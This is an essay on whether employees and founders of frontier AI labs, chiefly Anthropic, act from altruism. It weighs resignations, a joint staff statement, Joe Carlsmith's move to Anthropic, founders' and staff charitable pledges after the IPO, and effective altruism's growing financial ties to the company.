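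A new survey would have to account for people's wish to look good, which makes them more likely to tick "helping humanity" than "getting rich". Social scientists do this with a list experiment, which hides each person's response to a sensitive statement. Half of the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one, such as "I would leave if a less careful lab doubled my pay". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40% of the staff would leave for that offer. No lab appears to have published such a survey.

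Journalists have found some weaker evidence. The writer Jasmine Sun spoke to dozens of Anthropic employees for *The New York Times*. According to Shultz, Sun found that when they discussed the company's stock offering, they talked mostly about where to donate their shares. The employees weren't a random sample, and they knew they were talking to a journalist.

Taking a safety job at an AI lab is weaker evidence of altruism than it used to be. Ten years ago, someone who chose AI safety over finance usually gave up a lot of income and had to explain the choice to other people. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill notes that some employers now offer technical safety researchers about $1 million a year to start, including shares, for an exciting and prestigious role. An altruist and a careerist would both accept that offer, so the choices of people who turned money down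 are more useful evidence.

### Leaving before the money arrives

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly with AGI. OpenAI asked him to promise never to criticise it, and he refused, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. The shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth.

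OpenAI withdrew the threat once it became public, so he kept the shares. That doesn't weaken the evidence much, because he expected to lose them when he refused. He could have signed, left quietly and kept everything. It is hard to think of a selfish reason for him to refuse. He later became well known as a forecaster of AI progress, but he couldn't have counted on that.

Jacob Coxon's exit was far more public. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and posted seven messages. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) says they drew 169 million views. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. He told her that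 people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

He reportedly left two months before the shares vested, or became his. Anthropic went public ten weeks after he resigned, so he would have received them around the time they became easy to value, and could have sold them soon after. But he had worked there for only six weeks to four months, depending on the report, so most of what he gave up was pay for work he hadn't yet done, whereas Kokotajlo had already earned the shares he put at risk.

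Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI and opposes slowing it down, thinks the public got the wrong story. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was a long-standing believer in AI doom who entered the industry, then picked his moment to denounce it with help from the effective altruism network. He offers several pieces of evidence:

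- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. It has reportedly received money from two of the movement's funds.
- In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".
- 80,000 Hours has advised people for years to join the labs and change them from within.
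- Coxon told *Time* that he hopes to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

These links make it likely that Coxon knew the movement's ideas before he trained a large model. But the 2022 scholarship is weak evidence that anyone planned the 2026 resignation.

Even if someone planned the publicity for Coxon's message, that wouldn't make it insincere. A person who thinks his employer may get everyone killed has good reason to choose the day carefully, alert journalists and ask friends to spread the message. Whistleblowers in other industries do the same, with help from lawyers. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". He also thinks Coxon more or less presented himself as an ordinary programmer alarmed by the work. If that was a pretense, Coxon was dishonest about how he reached his view, but he would still hold it.

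Coxon's fear predates his salary, so it is probably sincere, which makes him more believable about his own motives. It also makes him less useful as a witness against Anthropic. When someone joins a lab unworried and leaves frightened, outsiders can infer that something there frightened them. Coxon was already frightened when he arrived, so he might have left any lab frightened, including a careful one.

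Goertzel's version also raises the harder question of why Coxon, with these fears, spent about three years making models more capable. He may have hoped to change the labs from inside, wanted to understand the technology before speaking about it, or been motivated partly by the pay, and all three could be true.

Some who stayed agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company has no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to paddo, Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%, and Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

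People with similar fears made opposite choices. Hubinger may stay because he thinks he can reduce the danger, because he likes the job and the shares, or both, and we can't tell which from his staying alone. If the most worried people keep resigning, a lab's remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind and the models are no safer.

### 1,171 signatures

Six weeks before Coxon left, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement about the pace of AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July. By the next day, the statement had 1,171 signatories.

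Employees at the biggest AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing by itself. News reports, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the statement as a demand to slow down, but its request was milder, and someone who thinks the current speed is fine could have signed it.

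Signing was also safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed, so a junior engineer had little reason to fear the boss. The financial risk was tiny too. Suppose a slowdown would cost an employee $5 million in share value, and one more signature makes it likelier by one in 100,000. The expected cost of signing is then

$5,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $50

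The statement is therefore weak evidence of how much any signer would give up. It is better evidence that worry about the pace is common inside the labs and shared by their leaders, although the signers were a minority of the staff, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November.

Asking the government to slow down every lab is convenient for employees who want to keep their jobs in the meantime, but that doesn't make the request insincere. If each lab would slow down only when the others did, the best thing a worried employee can ask for is a way to make them all do it.

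### Joe Carlsmith takes the job

Joe Carlsmith has explained in unusual detail why he joined a lab. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how advanced AI might seize power, and left in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In a wiser world, he writes, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

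He took the job anyway because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share the evidence, set an example for its rivals and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He believes these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

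He acknowledges some of the weak points. Imagining a world without Anthropic means asking what its staff would do instead, and some of them might do excellent safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

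Carlsmith adds that his own work at Anthropic could be worthwhile even if the company does more harm than good. This is true of some jobs, such as inspecting safety at a dangerous factory. But a well-meaning person could use the same argument to join almost any company, and each good recruit also makes the company look better. Carlsmith accepts that his move may lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and says he wrote the post partly to prevent that.

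One objection is that pay and status shape this kind of reasoning. A reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith answers in the post that he will try to keep his expenses low enough that he can leave, or see the shares collapse, without hardship. He admits that some risk of distorted judgment remains.

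An Anthropic employee with shares in the company gave a longer defence in the comments. The employee had pledged half of the shares to charity, and couldn't remember ever thinking about their value when arguing internally for something expensive. To the employee, the company's social environment seemed a far bigger influence than the shares. Another reader correctly replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the experiments on self-deception support this.

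The employee argued that giving up the shares would barely change the incentive. Colleagues had pledged far more money to similar causes, so an altruist at Anthropic would want the share price to rise even without owning any shares. The employee meant this as a reason not to worry about one person's holdings. But if the argument is right, the bias affects everyone who hopes for a donation from Anthropic's staff, including people who have never worked there.

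A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* pointed out that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Carlsmith's shares are a reason to believe him if he says that a new Claude model is dangerous, but a reason to seek another opinion if he says that it is safe.

The same distinction applies to his essay. There is little reason to doubt that his fears about AI are sincere, since he published them for years while a nonprofit paid him and repeated them as he was joining a company they could embarrass. But his belief that Anthropic does more good than harm suited his next career move, so outsiders should discount it somewhat, even though he seems to have argued for it honestly.

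### Eighty per cent of a fortune

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold the public 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock offering, and put the value of the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders together hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, worth about $140 billion at that price. Each has pledged to give 80% to philanthropy, which would total $112 billion.

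The founders' pledges don't bind them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its share offering documents, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't fixed the dates, the amounts or the recipients. Lawyers would probably describe any promise that isn't a contract this way, so the wording isn't a sign that the founders plan to back out. But people who want to bind themselves can, as Moskovitz and Tuna did by moving their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit.

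If the founders kept their pledge, they would still have $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each, so none of them would have to live differently. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder could also give away up to 98% of the shares held at the offering and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. Keeping the pledge would therefore be a good test of whether they want money for themselves, but it wouldn't show whether they want control.

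The promise at least predates the publicity about it. Amodei wrote about it in his January 2026 essay, but *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already mentioned it. The post took it from a recorded conversation between the founders, where it came up in passing. If the company had invented the promise to improve its image, it would have advertised it sooner.

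Amodei's giving goes back even further. In 2010, as a young scientist, he wrote on GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. Shultz cites this as an example of the movement's off-putting arithmetic. It is also some of the best evidence that Amodei's altruism isn't a corporate invention, because $10,000 was a lot of money for someone at that stage and few people were paying attention to him.

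### Matching gifts

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. According to a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites, staff have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares. That would be an average match of 2.3 to one, which implies that longer-serving employees pledged roughly two-thirds of the value.

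Matching a donation increases the good it does but makes it weaker evidence of the donor's altruism. An employee who values a dollar given to charity at 30 cents in her own pocket would keep her money if there were no match. With three-for-one matching, each dollar she gives up sends four dollars to charity, which she values at $1.20, so she donates. Tax deductions reduce the cost of giving further. Still, someone who cared nothing for charity would not donate at any match rate, unless colleagues pressured them.

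Other shareholders pay for much of this generosity, because the new shares dilute theirs. When the company showed its accounts to investors, Weinberg drew attention to the expense in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. It announced the fund in October, while it was preparing its stock offering and the public was turning against AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). Anthropic needed goodwill then, so the fund's timing fits reputation management better than the timing of the founders' pledge does. The company owns the fund outright and has not announced when it will pay anything out.

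### How much has anyone given?

| Promise | Estimated value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable, with most shares locked for up to a year |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Shares transferred, no date for payments |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion at $95 a share | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
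| Company match on staff pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the staff pledges |
| Gift to Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million through 2027 | First $500,000 paid |

The dollar value of the promises changes with the share price. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, and that fall alone reduced the promises' value by billions of dollars.

Anthropic has committed another $200 million to deal with AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a scheme that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help with AI. Because these are company programmes, outsiders can learn little from them about what individuals are willing to give up. The head of Daffy, a firm that runs charitable accounts for Anthropic's staff, told the Associated Press that people in AI "are giving now", but there is no published total for gifts by the founders or staff.

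It would be unfair to hold this against employees who aren't yet allowed to sell their shares. What they give after the restrictions end in 2027 will be a better test of their motives. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the new AI donors to feel more urgency. Employees can move shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. They can't take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for the fund to pay it out.

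The recipients of donations may reveal more about motives than the totals do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the government's savings scheme for American children. An effective altruist would struggle to justify this over bednets, which save a life for every $5,500 donated. The White House has spent months attacking the founder's company, which gives the company an obvious reason to want the gift. If the donation happens, it will look more like an attempt to improve relations with the government than an act of altruism.

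### Can a movement restrain the companies that pay for it?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Anthropic's staff pledges and the matching shares could be worth about nine times that, and some employees have said they will give to organisations close to effective altruism. Connor Williams argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to stop them, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead.

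*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's forum, describes how this could happen without anyone being corrupt. ("Moloch" is the rationalists' name for a bad outcome that competition produces although nobody wants it.) Groups that test Anthropic's models or do research it can use are well placed to receive money from its staff, while those that want it to stop, such as the campaign group PauseAI, probably won't get much.

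A small difference in funding can then change a whole field. Suppose a friendly group and a hostile group each start with $2 million a year. Donors raise the friendly group's budget by 50% a year and leave the other's alone. After four years, the friendly group has

$2 million × 1.5⁴ ≈ $10.1 million

It now spends about five-sixths of the money in the field, up from half. A journalist or legislator looking for an expert is far more likely to reach someone who thinks Anthropic should continue, even though nobody has taken a bribe or changed their mind.

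Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to effective altruists. If so, donors and recipients will also be friends, former colleagues and sometimes spouses, which makes it harder to refuse a grant or to publish a harsh report.

The movement's defenders can point out that many of Anthropic's strongest critics belong to it or are close to it. The movement's own forum published the post about the company's lack of candour. Moskovitz wants Anthropic to slow down, and Jaan Tallinn wants AI training to stop, although both made fortunes on paper from investing in the company. If Goertzel's story about Coxon is right, it also supports the defence, because the foundation of an early Anthropic investor helped pay for the education of a man who attacked Anthropic in front of millions of people. Goertzel's account of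 what the movement's money does conflicts at least partly with Williams's.

This reply is good evidence that the money hasn't silenced the movement so far, but it is less reassuring about the future. Moskovitz and Tallinn were already rich and can risk annoying anyone, whereas a nonprofit with eight staff and one large donor can't. Most of the criticism also came before the large donations, and criticizing a company's honesty is less drastic than funding a campaign to shut it down.

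Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their Anthropic shares as soon as they can, so that their charitable budgets no longer depend on the company's success. That wouldn't stop charities from hoping for further gifts from people who still work there. Charities can also look for donors outside Anthropic, since relying on ten donors who all work there is in effect relying on one funder. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They learned this at great expense from FTX.
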